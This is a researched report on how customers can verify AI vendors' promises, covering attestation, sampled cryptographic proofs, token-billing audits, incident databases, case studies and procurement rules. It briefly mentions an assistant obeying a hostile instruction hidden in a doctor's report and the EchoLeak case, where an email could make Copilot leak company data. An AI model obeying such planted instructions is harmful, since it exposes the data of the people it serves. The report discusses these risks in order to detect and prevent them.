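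Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a separate review, eight of them high-severity. One flaw let the system load settings after the processor had taken its measurement. A malicious insider could have used those settings to run code that copied messages, and the attestation would still have looked valid. The signed reports also contained no random number from the user, so someone who broke into one server once could have reused its report on a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed both flaws before launch. It fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues, partly fixed four, and explained why it left eight minor ones unfixed.

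Meta lets eligible researchers inspect its programs but keeps the model's weights and hidden instructions private. It logs hashes of both, so outsiders can see that the instructions have changed but cannot read them.

### Closing the gaps that tests leave

Cai and colleagues found that statistical tests of a model's identity often miss quantisation and occasional substitution, and they consider attestation the most robust solution. In their proposed design, the attested program checks a hash of the model's weights before using them, and a quantised copy fails because its hash is different. The customer can check every connection, so a provider gains nothing by recognising test questions.

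Anyone can calculate the right hash for an open model. For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, the insurer has no copy to hash, so it could check only that the hash stayed the same from day to day. That would still reveal a silent change to the weights. If OpenAI published the hash, a reseller's customers could confirm that they were getting the advertised model. The attested software would also need to lock the settings, including whether reasoning is on.

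Cai and colleagues measured the cost on one Nvidia H100 chip running a small Llama model with 8 billion weights.

| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

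They argue that the 3% matters most to providers, which serve many customers at once and charge by the token. The 3% figure may be optimistic for large models. Guo and colleagues cite a separate estimate of about 20% for the same chip. A large model also has to run on several chips, and Meta warns that the H100 generation doesn't encrypt the fast links between them.

The larger obstacle is that attestation requires the provider's cooperation. The provider has to buy suitable hardware, publish its serving software and offer the signed reports, and a provider that is secretly substituting models has an obvious reason not to.

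### Proofs of the calculation itself

A cryptographic proof of computation lets a provider show that it did a particular calculation correctly, without revealing the model. The claim has the form

*y* = *f*(*x*, *w*)

Here *x* is the medical report, *y* is the summary, *w* is the model's secret weights and *f* is the published procedure for running the model. The provider rewrites the calculation as a very long list of equations that all hold only if every step is right, then produces a short proof that they all hold. The customer can check the proof with far less work than repeating the calculation. When the proof reveals nothing about *w*, cryptographers call it a zero-knowledge proof.

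Producing the proof takes a lot of computation. A model with 70 billion weights typically does about 140 billion multiplications and additions for each token, so a 300-token summary takes about 42 trillion, and the proof has to account for all of them. Guo and colleagues add that existing proof systems require whole-number arithmetic. AI chips are designed to work with rounded decimals, and can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation. A provider would have to convert its model to whole-number arithmetic, which runs inefficiently on those chips.

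Such a proof also does not protect the claimant's privacy. It hides the weights from the insurer, but the provider still reads the medical report and could keep a copy.

### Proving only a sample

IMMACULATE, published by Guo and colleagues in February 2026, avoids most of the overhead by requiring proofs for only a small random sample of requests. The provider first publishes a hash of its full-precision model, which commits it to that model without revealing it. With each answer, the provider also sends a hash of a record of the model's choices. The record takes up about 1 KB per token or less. An auditor poses as a customer, waits for the answer, and then demands a proof. If the provider altered the record at that point, it would no longer match the hash already sent.

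To produce the proof, the provider reruns the request on the full-precision model, making it follow the same sequence of tokens. At each step it compares the probabilities that the two versions gave to the possible next tokens. One measure of the difference is the total variation distance:

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ × the sum of |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ| over all tokens *i*

Suppose the model that answered gave "asthma" a 70% chance and "bronchitis" 30%, while the full-precision model gives them 65% and 35%. The distance between the two is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. Even an honest provider's model differs a little from the full-precision one, because providers normally round to 16 bits. Guo and colleagues counted how often the distance exceeded 0.1.

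| Model the provider claims to run | Honest service | Rounded to 8 bits | Replaced by a smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 0.017% of steps | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 0.17% of steps | 4.8% | 28% |

The auditor flags an answer if too many of its steps show a large difference. In the experiments, this caught at least 42% of answers from a smaller model and between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from a quantised one. It flagged none of the answers from the promised model. Guo and colleagues put the false alarm rate below one in 100,000, but they extrapolated this figure from only a few thousand requests.

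Repeated checks make up for the low detection rates. Guo and colleagues suggest running about 3,000 checks a day and rejecting the provider after four or more flags. In their example, the provider cheats on one request in ten. If audits catch 1% of the cheated answers, the auditor would have about a 35% chance of seeing at least four flags in a day, and the provider would have about a two-in-a-million chance of escaping for 30 days.

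Keeping the records slowed the service by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the original answer, but a very large provider would need to prove only a tiny share of its answers. For a provider with 300 million requests a day, 3,000 daily proofs would cover one request in 100,000 and add less than 1% to the total computing time. For a provider with 300,000 requests a day, the same number of proofs would cover 1% of requests and take four to nine times as long as producing all the answers. The smaller provider could run fewer proofs, but any cheating would then take longer to detect.

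The prototype still depends on trusted hardware, because it produces its "proofs" inside a protected area of an Intel processor. The provider needs such processors only for the audits and can keep serving customers on ordinary graphics chips. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust Intel but would take much more computation. Keeping the record also conflicts with zero data retention, because the record contains enough to reconstruct the answer. The provider would need an exception to keep it even briefly.

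### Charges for tokens nobody sees

Suppose a model produces 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 300-token summary, but the provider bills for 3,300 tokens instead of 2,300. The insurer pays 43% more for the same text.

IMMACULATE checks the bill by requiring a proof that both the answer and the token count follow from the recorded steps. A provider could add 1,000 dummy steps to inflate the bill, but the full-precision model would not have taken them, so padding amounts to running a different model. Guo and colleagues prove this mathematically but didn't test it, so their experiments don't show how often an audit would catch a padded bill.

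The proof also can't show that the reasoning was necessary. A provider could instruct the model to think for longer than it needs to, and the model would really have generated every extra token. Guo and colleagues exclude cheating that raises the provider's own costs, but a provider could still profit from the extra tokens if it charged more for each one than it cost to produce.

Another method, CoIn, has the provider commit to a coded version of each hidden token, so that a checker can verify how many tokens there are and whether they are relevant. Guo and colleagues object that the provider could pad the hidden reasoning with relevant text from a cheaper model. Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character instead of by the token. That removes the profit from splitting a word into more tokens, but a customer can't count the characters in hidden reasoning either.

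### When the right program gives the wrong answer

If the insurer's vendor adopted all of this and every check succeeded, the insurer would know that the promised model wrote each summary, at full precision and with the agreed settings, and that the bill was correct. The assistant could still name the wrong illness, make more mistakes with some groups of claimants than with others, or obey a hostile instruction hidden in a doctor's report. The proof would still be valid, because the genuine program produced those answers.

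The insurer would still need its own accuracy test, but attestation would let it confirm that the version it tested in March was still writing summaries in April.

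## How are failures usually discovered?

Few customers can get attestation or cryptographic proofs yet, so most learn that a system has failed when somebody complains, runs a test, leaks a document or finds the fault by accident. Counts of how often each of these happens would help customers decide which to rely on, but nobody seems to have produced good ones for AI systems.

### What the incident databases record

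Several public databases collect AI failures, mostly from news reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combined three of them and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. It labelled each incident by type of risk and the organisations responsible, among other things, but not by who noticed the problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, also leaves out how each one was reported.

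*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 reports of privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024, and recorded whether victims, journalists, authorities, researchers, companies or insiders first told the public. In these cases, AI developers and the organisations using AI seldom reported their own incidents. But whoever told the public may not have discovered the problem, since a newspaper can publish what an employee noticed. Also, 78 of the 202 incidents involved deepfakes or other fake content, where usually no vendor had broken a promise to a customer.

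*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 events involving AI agents and similar systems and sorted them by how they were discovered.

| How the event surfaced | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| A flaw disclosed responsibly, normally after a private report to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
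| A researcher's demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The last two groups make up 59% of the records, so people who look for flaws supply much of what the public knows about agents. They nearly always publish before anyone has documented any harm. The categories don't show who noticed the 202 events in the first two groups, which include most of the harm. The registry also depends heavily on a few sources. One security blog supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products, warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail.

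*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) examined 36 public failures and found that no alarm went off in 19 of them (53%). People discovered those 19 through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint, but the paper doesn't give the number for each. The cases came largely from court documents, regulators and the press, so serious failures are overrepresented. One case, the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, involved ordinary software rather than AI.

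### Fraud and computer intrusions

Two older fields have better counts of how failures are discovered. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about frauds that people committed against the organisations they worked for. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

| How the organisation first detected the fraud | Share of cases | Typical duration before detection |
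|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 months |

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and staff at suppliers 11%. Employees' tips therefore uncovered about 24% of all the cases, roughly 12 times as many as external audits. Organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report fraud typically detected it after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one.

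External audits may still be useful despite the 2% figure. Auditors may deter frauds that would otherwise appear in the figures, and colleagues who are there every day have more chances to notice fraud. The sample also contains only frauds that somebody caught and a member investigated.

The comparison with AI works best for deliberate deception, because if a vendor secretly swaps models or keeps prompts it promised to delete, some of its staff have to know. But in ACFE's cases the employer is the victim and has a reason to act on a tip, while an AI vendor's employee who reports a broken promise to her manager may be telling someone who profits from it. The comparison fails for unintended mistakes, such as the claims assistant misreading handwritten reports, because there may be no colleague who knows about them.

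Investigations of computer break-ins offer a closer comparison for stolen data. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, covers break-ins that the firm investigated in 2025. The organisation that was broken into found the first evidence itself in 52% of these investigations, an outsider told it in 34%, and the attackers told it in 14%. Organisations had found the first evidence themselves in 43% of cases a year earlier, so these proportions can change quickly. Intruders typically went unnoticed for nine days when the organisation found them and 25 days when an outsider did.

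The three inference providers that Dragos warned about stolen prompts would belong in the 34%. But Mandiant sees only the break-ins it investigates, and it records how the attacked company found out. If an inference provider found its own intruder, its customers would still depend on the provider to tell them. A vendor that quietly serves a cheaper model also has no reason to announce it, unlike ransomware attackers, who demand money to restore the victim's files and were the first to tell the victim in 44% of ransomware cases.

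### A whistleblower: AllHere

In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched "Ed", a chatbot for pupils and parents built by the startup AllHere. The contract was worth up to $6 million, and the district promised to protect pupils' data.

Chris Whiteley, a former senior director of software engineering at AllHere, told the education news site The 74 that the chatbot broke the district's own privacy rules. He alleged that it put pupils' personal information into prompts that didn't need it, shared those prompts with other companies unnecessarily, and processed data on servers abroad. The 74 published his account in early July, a little over three months after the launch. Whiteley said he had already told the district, its inspector general and state officials, and that none had replied.

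The inspector general then opened an investigation. The district had already switched the chatbot off, because AllHere had run short of money and put most of its staff on unpaid leave. Whiteley had been able to see which companies received children's details because he had worked on the software, but a parent chatting with Ed could not have seen this.

### Journalists: MyCity

In October 2023, New York City launched its MyCity chatbot, which used Microsoft's AI services. The city said the chatbot would give business owners trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was advising people to break the law. The chatbot told users that employers could take a share of workers' tips, landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash.

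Anyone could have come across the errors for about five months. The reporters found them without special access, by asking questions whose correct answers they could look up. Ordinary use was unlikely to reveal these mistakes, because a shop owner who asked because she didn't know the law had no reason to doubt the reply.

The city defended the chatbot as a trial, strengthened its warnings and kept it online. In January 2026, almost two years after the first report, a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down. The fault was found quickly once somebody tested for it, but publicity didn't force the city to take the chatbot offline.

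### Security researchers: Paradox.ai

McDonald's restaurants use a hiring system from Paradox.ai, whose chatbot, Olivia, screens applicants and collects their contact details. McDonald's and its applicants relied on Paradox.ai to keep that information private.

In June 2025 two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, looked at the system after reading online complaints about Olivia's odd answers. They found a login page for Paradox's staff and got in with "123456" as both the username and the password. The account belonged to a test restaurant. They could then open other applicants' records by changing a number in the requests their browser sent. They estimated that up to 64 million records were accessible this way.

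Paradox and McDonald's fixed the flaw within about a day of the researchers' report. Paradox said that nobody had used the test account since 2019 and that it should have been closed, so the weak password may have worked for about six years. Paradox also said that the researchers had viewed only a handful of applicants' details and that no one else had got in. It announced a programme to pay outsiders who report flaws.

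None of this required knowledge of AI. Talking to Olivia would not have revealed the password, and testing its answers would have missed the more serious fault.

### A curious user: Cursor

The company behind Cursor, a popular program for writing software with AI, released a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. It presented Composer 2 as its own, and the announcement didn't mention that it was built on another company's model.

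Within about a day, a user known online as Fynn changed the address where Cursor sent its requests and found an internal model name containing "kimi-k2p5". Kimi K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. One of its executives said the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing that went into the final model, and Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. A co-founder said Cursor should have named Kimi from the start. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model with permission, through the inference provider Fireworks AI.

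This was more an omission than a broken promise, since customers got the model Cursor had trained. But a company that bans Chinese models would have wanted to know. Fynn identified the base model in a day, which might have been hard to do with statistical tests because further training changes a model's answers. The discovery depended on Cursor leaving a revealing name in its software, which a vendor that wanted to hide the base model could have changed.

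### A vendor's notice: confidential emails in Copilot

Companies that use Microsoft 365 can label emails "confidential" and set a rule to stop Copilot from processing them. In January 2026 Microsoft found that Copilot's chat was summarising some of these emails anyway. A coding error let the chat read labelled messages in people's Drafts and Sent Items folders.

Microsoft notified its customers' administrators of the fault, and began releasing a fix in early February. The public learned of it on 18 February, when the technology news site BleepingComputer reported on the notice. This was four weeks after the date Microsoft gave for detecting the fault. Microsoft said the error had not given anyone information they weren't already allowed to see, which makes it less serious than a leak to outsiders. But the companies had set the rule because they didn't want Copilot to handle those emails at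 all.

A vendor's announcement of a failure doesn't necessarily show who discovered it. A customer's complaint may have prompted the announcement, as happened with Anthropic's account of its 2025 faults. The same may be true of the break-ins that three companies that supply software developers disclosed that autumn, which Arghire (2026) reports in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*. Counting such announcements as vendors' discoveries would credit vendors with finding problems that others may have found first.

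### Twelve cases compared

The delay in this table runs from the start of the failure, where known, until the public learned of it.

| Case | Promise or expectation | Failure | Who raised the alarm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllHere | Protect pupils' data | Alleged needless sharing of personal details | Former employee | About 3 months from launch |
| MyCity | Trusted business information | Advice to break the law | Journalists | About 5 months |
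| Paradox.ai | Keep applicants' data private | Guessable password exposed records | Security researchers | Up to 6 years |
| Cursor | A model of its own | Didn't name the base model | User | About 1 day |
| Copilot and confidential emails | Obey customers' rules | Summarised labelled emails | Microsoft, possibly after a complaint | 4 weeks from detection |
| Delve | Genuine security audits | Allegedly invented evidence and conclusions | Client, after a leak | Unclear; Delve began in 2023 |
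| Three inference providers | Keep prompts secure | Attackers copied requests | Security company | About 4 months |
| Epic's sepsis model | AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 | AUROC of 0.63 at one hospital system | Customer's researchers | About 3 years from release |
| Copilot's audit log | Record the files Copilot opens | Missing entries | Outside security specialists | Start unknown; fixed a year after the first public warning |
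| Claude in 2025 | Consistent quality | Three faults made answers worse | Users, then Anthropic | About 6 weeks until the full explanation |
| EchoLeak | Keep company data inside | An email could make Copilot leak it | Security startup | At least 5 months |
| Ontario's AI scribes | Suitable for clinics to buy | Errors in all 20 products | Public auditor | Unknown |

In ten of the twelve cases, someone outside the vendor raised the alarm. The exceptions are AllHere, where a former employee raised it, and Copilot's handling of confidential emails. No examiner issuing a security or AI certificate raised the alarm, though Ontario's public auditor did in one case.

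The delays vary with how much work it took to see the fault. Fynn needed one internal name, whereas the Michigan researchers needed tens of thousands of hospital records. Most of the people who found faults could see more than a normal user because they had worked on the software, gathered many records, planted bait or asked questions whose answers they already knew. Chance also helped, as with Delve's open spreadsheet and the gap in Copilot's log.

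### Failures that never become public

Twelve cases chosen to illustrate different ways of discovering failures can't show how common each way is. Adding more public cases wouldn't solve this, because vendors and customers can keep the failures they find private.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps between a failure and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and tell someone who will report it. The report then has to reach the database and be accepted as relevant. A shocking chatbot answer in English can pass all these steps in a day, but the harm from a scoring system that slightly disadvantages people in certain postcodes may never be detected or traced to AI.

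Suppose vendors and customers privately find 80 of every 100 failures, and outsiders find the other 20. If 5% of the private discoveries and 80% of the outsiders' become public, the public will hear of 20 failures, 16 of them found by outsiders. Outsiders will then account for 80% of the publicly known failures, although they found only 20% of the total.

Vendors and customers often have reasons not to publicize failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect detailed records of their own systems' failures but have little incentive to share some of what they find. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out that developers who use AI at work may be unable to publish a suspicious exchange because it contains confidential material. A customer that finds a fault may also want a refund or a repair more than publicity.

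Some buyers discovered a problem privately when DeepDelver's company, a Delve client, couldn't produce the documents behind its audit, and they turned the company down. No count of AI incidents includes these discoveries, and the public knows about them only because DeepDelver later described what happened.

Surveys can reveal some of these private failures. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) summarises VentureBeat's surveys of businesses that test AI systems before release. Across the surveys, roughly 42% to 52% of respondents said that in the past 12 months they had released an AI agent or feature that passed their internal tests but later failed in use. In October 2026 the figure was 42%, and about half of those businesses' failures had reached customers.

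If the October figures are roughly right, companies never disclose many of their failures. For example, if 10,000 businesses tested their AI systems and 42% had at least one such failure in a year, there would be at least 4,200 failures that year. The AI Incident Database, one of the best-known public collections, held 1,460 incidents in total when Mengesha and colleagues described it in 2026.

The surveys are weak evidence for an exact rate, though. Kota doesn't say how many people responded or how VentureBeat found them, and people who answer a technology site's questions about AI failures may have had more failures than most. Even with 100 randomly chosen respondents, the 42% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, enough to cover most of the difference between the surveys. "Failed" could mean anything from a clumsy answer to a data leak. The businesses were also reporting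 on systems they had released, which may include some they built themselves. Kota doesn't say whether staff, customers or monitoring software noticed the failures.

Outsiders also keep some discoveries private. A security researcher may report a flaw under a confidentiality agreement, or accept a payment and never publish. Vendors and customers probably keep many more discoveries private, so public cases probably exaggerate the share of failures that outsiders find, but it isn't certain by how much. No count includes the failures that nobody has found.

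New reporting laws are unlikely to show soon how failures are usually discovered. Mengesha and colleagues found that the reporting duties in the EU, California and New York cover only certain systems or severe events, and don't require authorities to publish individual reports. Even if authorities published every report, the usual means of discovery would remain unclear unless each report stated who first noticed the failure and when it began.

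The insurer can keep such a record for its own suppliers, noting when each fault began, who first noticed it, and whether the vendor already knew. If the insurer learns about most of the letters that name the wrong illness from claimants' complaints, its weekly tests and staff reviews are missing errors they should catch.

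## When is checking worth its cost, and who should do it?

The insurer can use a record of past faults to decide which vendors to watch, but not how much to spend on watching them. The right amount depends partly on why vendors break promises. Some breaches save the vendor money, and the risk of being caught can deter them. Others are accidents, which checks can catch early but not deter.

### The inspection game

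Game theorists describe the deliberate kind as an inspection game. The vendor decides whether to cut corners, for instance by serving a cheaper model, and the customer decides whether to check. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. Cutting corners doesn't pay when

chance of a check × chance that it detects the breach × penalty > saving

Suppose the cheaper model would save the vendor $50,000 a year. The table shows how often the customer would have to check to make cheating unprofitable.

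| Breaches the test detects | Penalty of $100,000 | Penalty of $200,000 | Penalty of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Never enough | Never enough | More than 25% of the time |
| 50% | Never enough | More than 50% | More than 10% |
| 90% | More than 56% | More than 28% | More than 6% |

A penalty in a contract deters the vendor only if the customer also checks, because the formula multiplies the penalty by the chance of being caught. Even a perfect test won't deter a vendor that would lose less than the $50,000 saving if caught. Losing the customer's business is a penalty even without a contract, but it may be smaller than the saving. A liability cap can keep the penalty too low for any test to deter the vendor.

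The contract can also give the customer the right to check. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends terms that allow trial runs, red-team tests and audits, and require the vendor to report material changes. It calls a well-drafted contract "necessary but not sufficient", since somebody still has to use those rights.

Customers have their own reason to skip checks. Suppose the 90% test costs $9,000 and the customer receives the $200,000 penalty if it catches a breach. The test pays for itself only if the chance that the vendor is cheating exceeds 5%, because 0.05 × 0.9 × $200,000 = $9,000. If vendors cheat less often than that, customers save money by not testing, which makes cheating attractive again. In equilibrium, the vendor cheats 5% of the time and the customer checks 28% of the time. If the test cost $900, the vendor would cheat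 only 0.5% of the time, but the customer would still check 28% of the time.

A customer can do better by committing in advance to random tests. An insurer with 30 such vendors could tell them all that it will test nine of them each year, chosen at random. Each vendor would then face an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.9 × $200,000 = $54,000, slightly more than it could save. The insurer has to run the tests even in years when it expects to find nothing, or the vendors will stop believing it.

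The formula ignores false alarms. If honest vendors are sometimes penalized too, cheating adds less to a vendor's risk, so the formula should subtract the false alarm rate from the detection rate. With a 5% false alarm rate, the customer would have to use the 50% test more than 56% of the time, not 50%. A test that flags honest and dishonest vendors equally often has no deterrent effect, however often the customer runs it.

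### When the breach is an accident

According to Anthropic, the three faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 were accidents, so there was no decision to cheat for a penalty to deter. A penalty might persuade a vendor to test its updates more carefully, but it can't deter a mistake the vendor doesn't know it is making. It also does little about thieves who copy prompts, or about a supplier further down the chain that the vendor can't see.

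The value of checking for accidents comes from finding them sooner. Reviewing 200 of the claims assistant's summaries, at ten minutes each, takes about 33 hours and costs about $2,000 if staff time costs $60 an hour. Suppose there is a 10% chance in any quarter that the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%, and that finding out would save the insurer $50,000. As calculated earlier, a review of this size detects such a rise 79% of the time. It is therefore worth

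0.10 × 0.79 × $50,000 = $3,950

The insurer should do the review. If the chance of such a rise were 5%, the review would roughly break even. A system that drafts staff newsletters might not justify a review at any plausible error rate, but a hospital's sepsis alerts would justify a much more extensive one. This calculation hardly matters for some cheap checks. A model-identity test can cost less than a dollar in usage fees, although somebody has to set it up and interpret the result.

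### Why customers check too little

Suppose a vendor has 500 customers, and a thorough test costing $20,000 would save them an average of $1,000 each. The test is worth $500,000 to the group, but a customer that would save only $1,000 won't pay $20,000 for it. Even a customer large enough to pay for the test alone might wait in the hope that another will, which economists call free-riding.

Sharing the cost of a check works when the answer is the same for every customer, such as whether an inference provider has configured a model properly. It works less well for accuracy. The four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model needed different alert thresholds, so a fifth hospital could use their results to judge whether the model was promising but would still have to choose its own threshold. A vendor can also treat customers differently, so a test through one account may miss what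 happens in another.

### Moonshot's comparison of providers

A model's developer may be willing to pay for a shared test. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company whose model Cursor used, releases its Kimi models for other companies to run. After users complained that some of those companies' services worked badly, Moonshot AI began testing the services and publishing the results for each named company in its *K2 Vendor Verifier*.

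The test sends 4,000 requests to each service and looks at tool calls, the instructions a model writes when it wants other software to do something, such as search a file. It first measures whether the service calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's official service. Precision (*P*) is the share of the service's calls that the official one also made, and recall (*R*) is the share of the official calls that the service also made. The score combines them:

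F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If *P* is 80% and *R* is 72%, the score is about 76%. Moonshot's official service also averaged about 76% in repeated runs of Kimi K2 Thinking, because the model's choices are partly random. Moonshot therefore accepted any score above 73%. For the older Kimi K2 0905, the official service averaged 84% and the pass mark was 80%. The test then checks what share of each service's tool calls follow the required format.

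These are some of the results from 15 November 2025.

| Company | K2 Thinking: similarity score | K2 Thinking: correct format | K2 0905: similarity score | K2 0905: correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Passed | 100% | Passed | 100% |
| DeepInfra | Passed | 87% | Passed | 100% |
| Together AI | Passed | 85% | Passed | 72% |
| Novita | 72% (failed) | 96% | Passed | 100% |
| Chutes | 68% (failed) | 83% | Passed | 97% |

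Two other companies failed on the older model, Groq with 70% and Nebius with 51%. Novita missed the pass mark for K2 Thinking by less than one percentage point, which is weak evidence of a fault. Chutes called tools on 3,657 requests, compared with 1,958 for the official service, so its version clearly differed in some way.

A customer's software may fail when a tool call has the wrong format, so a service that gets the format wrong in 28% of calls is a problem whatever the cause. But perfect formatting doesn't prove that a service runs the right model. Moonshot AI advises companies to use software that forces answers into the required format, and that software could also work on a substitute model. Groq got every format right on the older model and still failed on similarity.

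Many of the faults were probably accidents. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant portion of users' complaints to wrong settings for how the model picks words. The free software that companies use to run models also did badly. One popular program, vLLM, got 76% of formats right on the older model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's investigation using Moonshot's test, and recommends newer versions of the files that lay out conversations for Kimi. Anyone who used the older files would have had the problem without meaning to cheat.

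Moonshot has since replaced the test with a broader one that includes reading text in images, solving long mathematics problems and writing software. A full trial run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the run would cost $720, which is trivial for a developer but more than many customers would spend to check one provider. Moonshot also gives providers early access to new models so they can find faults before release, and has promised to publish a table of results.

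Moonshot has mixed motives. It sells access to Kimi itself, so it gains customers if rival services look bad, but it also suffers if people blame the model for those services' mistakes. Moonshot published half the test questions and the code, so others can repeat much of its work, but a dishonest provider can also recognise those questions. The test doesn't help customers of closed models, whose developers have seldom published comparisons of this kind.

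### Marketplaces and testing bodies

Routers can spread the cost of a check over many customers, and they can remove a provider that fails. OpenRouter removed a provider after Dragos found stolen prompts, and it is setting up continuous canary tests. In *Kimi vendor verifier*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, the operator of a smaller gateway called Glama wrote that it had removed all outside providers because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". The comment gave no test results, and removing every provider would also have excluded honest ones, which a better test would let a marketplace keep. Customers should ask which tests a marketplace runs and what happens to providers that fail.

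Hospitals could share testing laboratories. In a 2024 article in the medical journal JAMA, a group of US researchers and health officials proposed a national network of laboratories to test medical AI. These could help small hospitals with too few cases or staff to test a model well. But if vendors paid for the testing, the laboratories would face the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's pollution auditors, and if hospitals paid, the smallest might not join. Public money would avoid both problems.

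A government that approves products for many buyers is also well placed to test them. Ontario would have had to pay to test each of its 20 approved AI scribes on 300 consultations beforehand, but every clinic could have used the results.

### What public buyers require

The US government can demand terms that a small insurer can't. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), sets rules for how federal agencies buy AI. It covers contracts that agencies put out to bid from about the end of September 2025, and older contracts they extend after that. It exempts national security systems and common products with AI built in, such as word processors.

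| Subject | What the memorandum requires |
|---|---|
| Testing | Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, and the vendor must provide the access and time |
| Test data | The agency must define its own, keep it from the vendor where possible and make it resemble real use |
| Use of data | Contracts must permanently ban training commercial or public AI on the agency's non-public data without its explicit consent |
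| Notice of changes | Agencies "should consider" requiring notice before the vendor adds new AI features |

The right to test is strong on paper. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but must then ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. Contracts also can't stop an agency from sharing test results internally. The rule on notice is much weaker. The memorandum encourages, but doesn't require, agencies to make new versions meet a performance standard before release, or to make the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short.

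The memorandum binds agencies, so a vendor owes these duties only once they are in its contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has drafted a standard clause for language models that handle government data. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the June 2026 version bans training on that data. The clause also sets separate duties for the companies that develop the model, run it, adapt it and sell the finished service. This could close a gap for the insurer, whose own contract covers only the company that sells the finished service. The draft also requires notice of incidents within 72 hours, according to PubKGroup.

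GSA narrowed the clause after companies objected to a first draft in March. Under the new version, contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, which protects vendors but limits what an agency can inspect. CGP (2026), an association of contractors, still thought the wording was too broad and warned that it could discourage companies from using AI. The clause was still a proposal when comments closed in August 2026, so agencies could not yet rely on it.

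European public buyers have a voluntary counterpart. In March 2025, a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published updated model contract clauses for AI. The version for high-risk systems lets the buyer audit the supplier and allows the supplier to use the buyer's data only to carry out the contract, unless the two agree otherwise. A buyer has these rights only if it negotiates them into the contract.

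### Who answers for harm

If the claims assistant's mistake leads the insurer to reject a valid claim, the claimant will probably blame the insurer, which made the decision. The insurer can try to recover its loss from the vendor. A US court hearing a lawsuit over hiring software may decide whether people harmed by a purchased system can also sue its vendor.

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software discriminated against him when he applied for jobs at other companies. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Its tools can compare an applicant's skills with a job's requirements, and recruiters decide what to do with the results. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. According to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth, she partly wanted to avoid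 loopholes in liability. Without agent liability, an employer could hand the screening to a vendor that the law didn't reach.

The case has since grown. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective claim of age discrimination. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law and federal disability law proceed, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. The disability claim alleges that the software treats signs such as gaps in employment as a stand-in for illness. Workday replied that its tools look only at qualifications, that it tests them rigorously for bias and that they don't make hiring decisions. In July Lin refused to let it appeal early against a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

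The applicants have had trouble getting the evidence they need. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a ruling of 29 May 2026 that let Workday withhold its bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected both the data and the results. Workday could therefore tell the public that it tested for bias without showing the applicants what it found. The court also decided that Workday didn't control its customers' records of applicants, although some of those customers had told the applicants to get the records from Workday.

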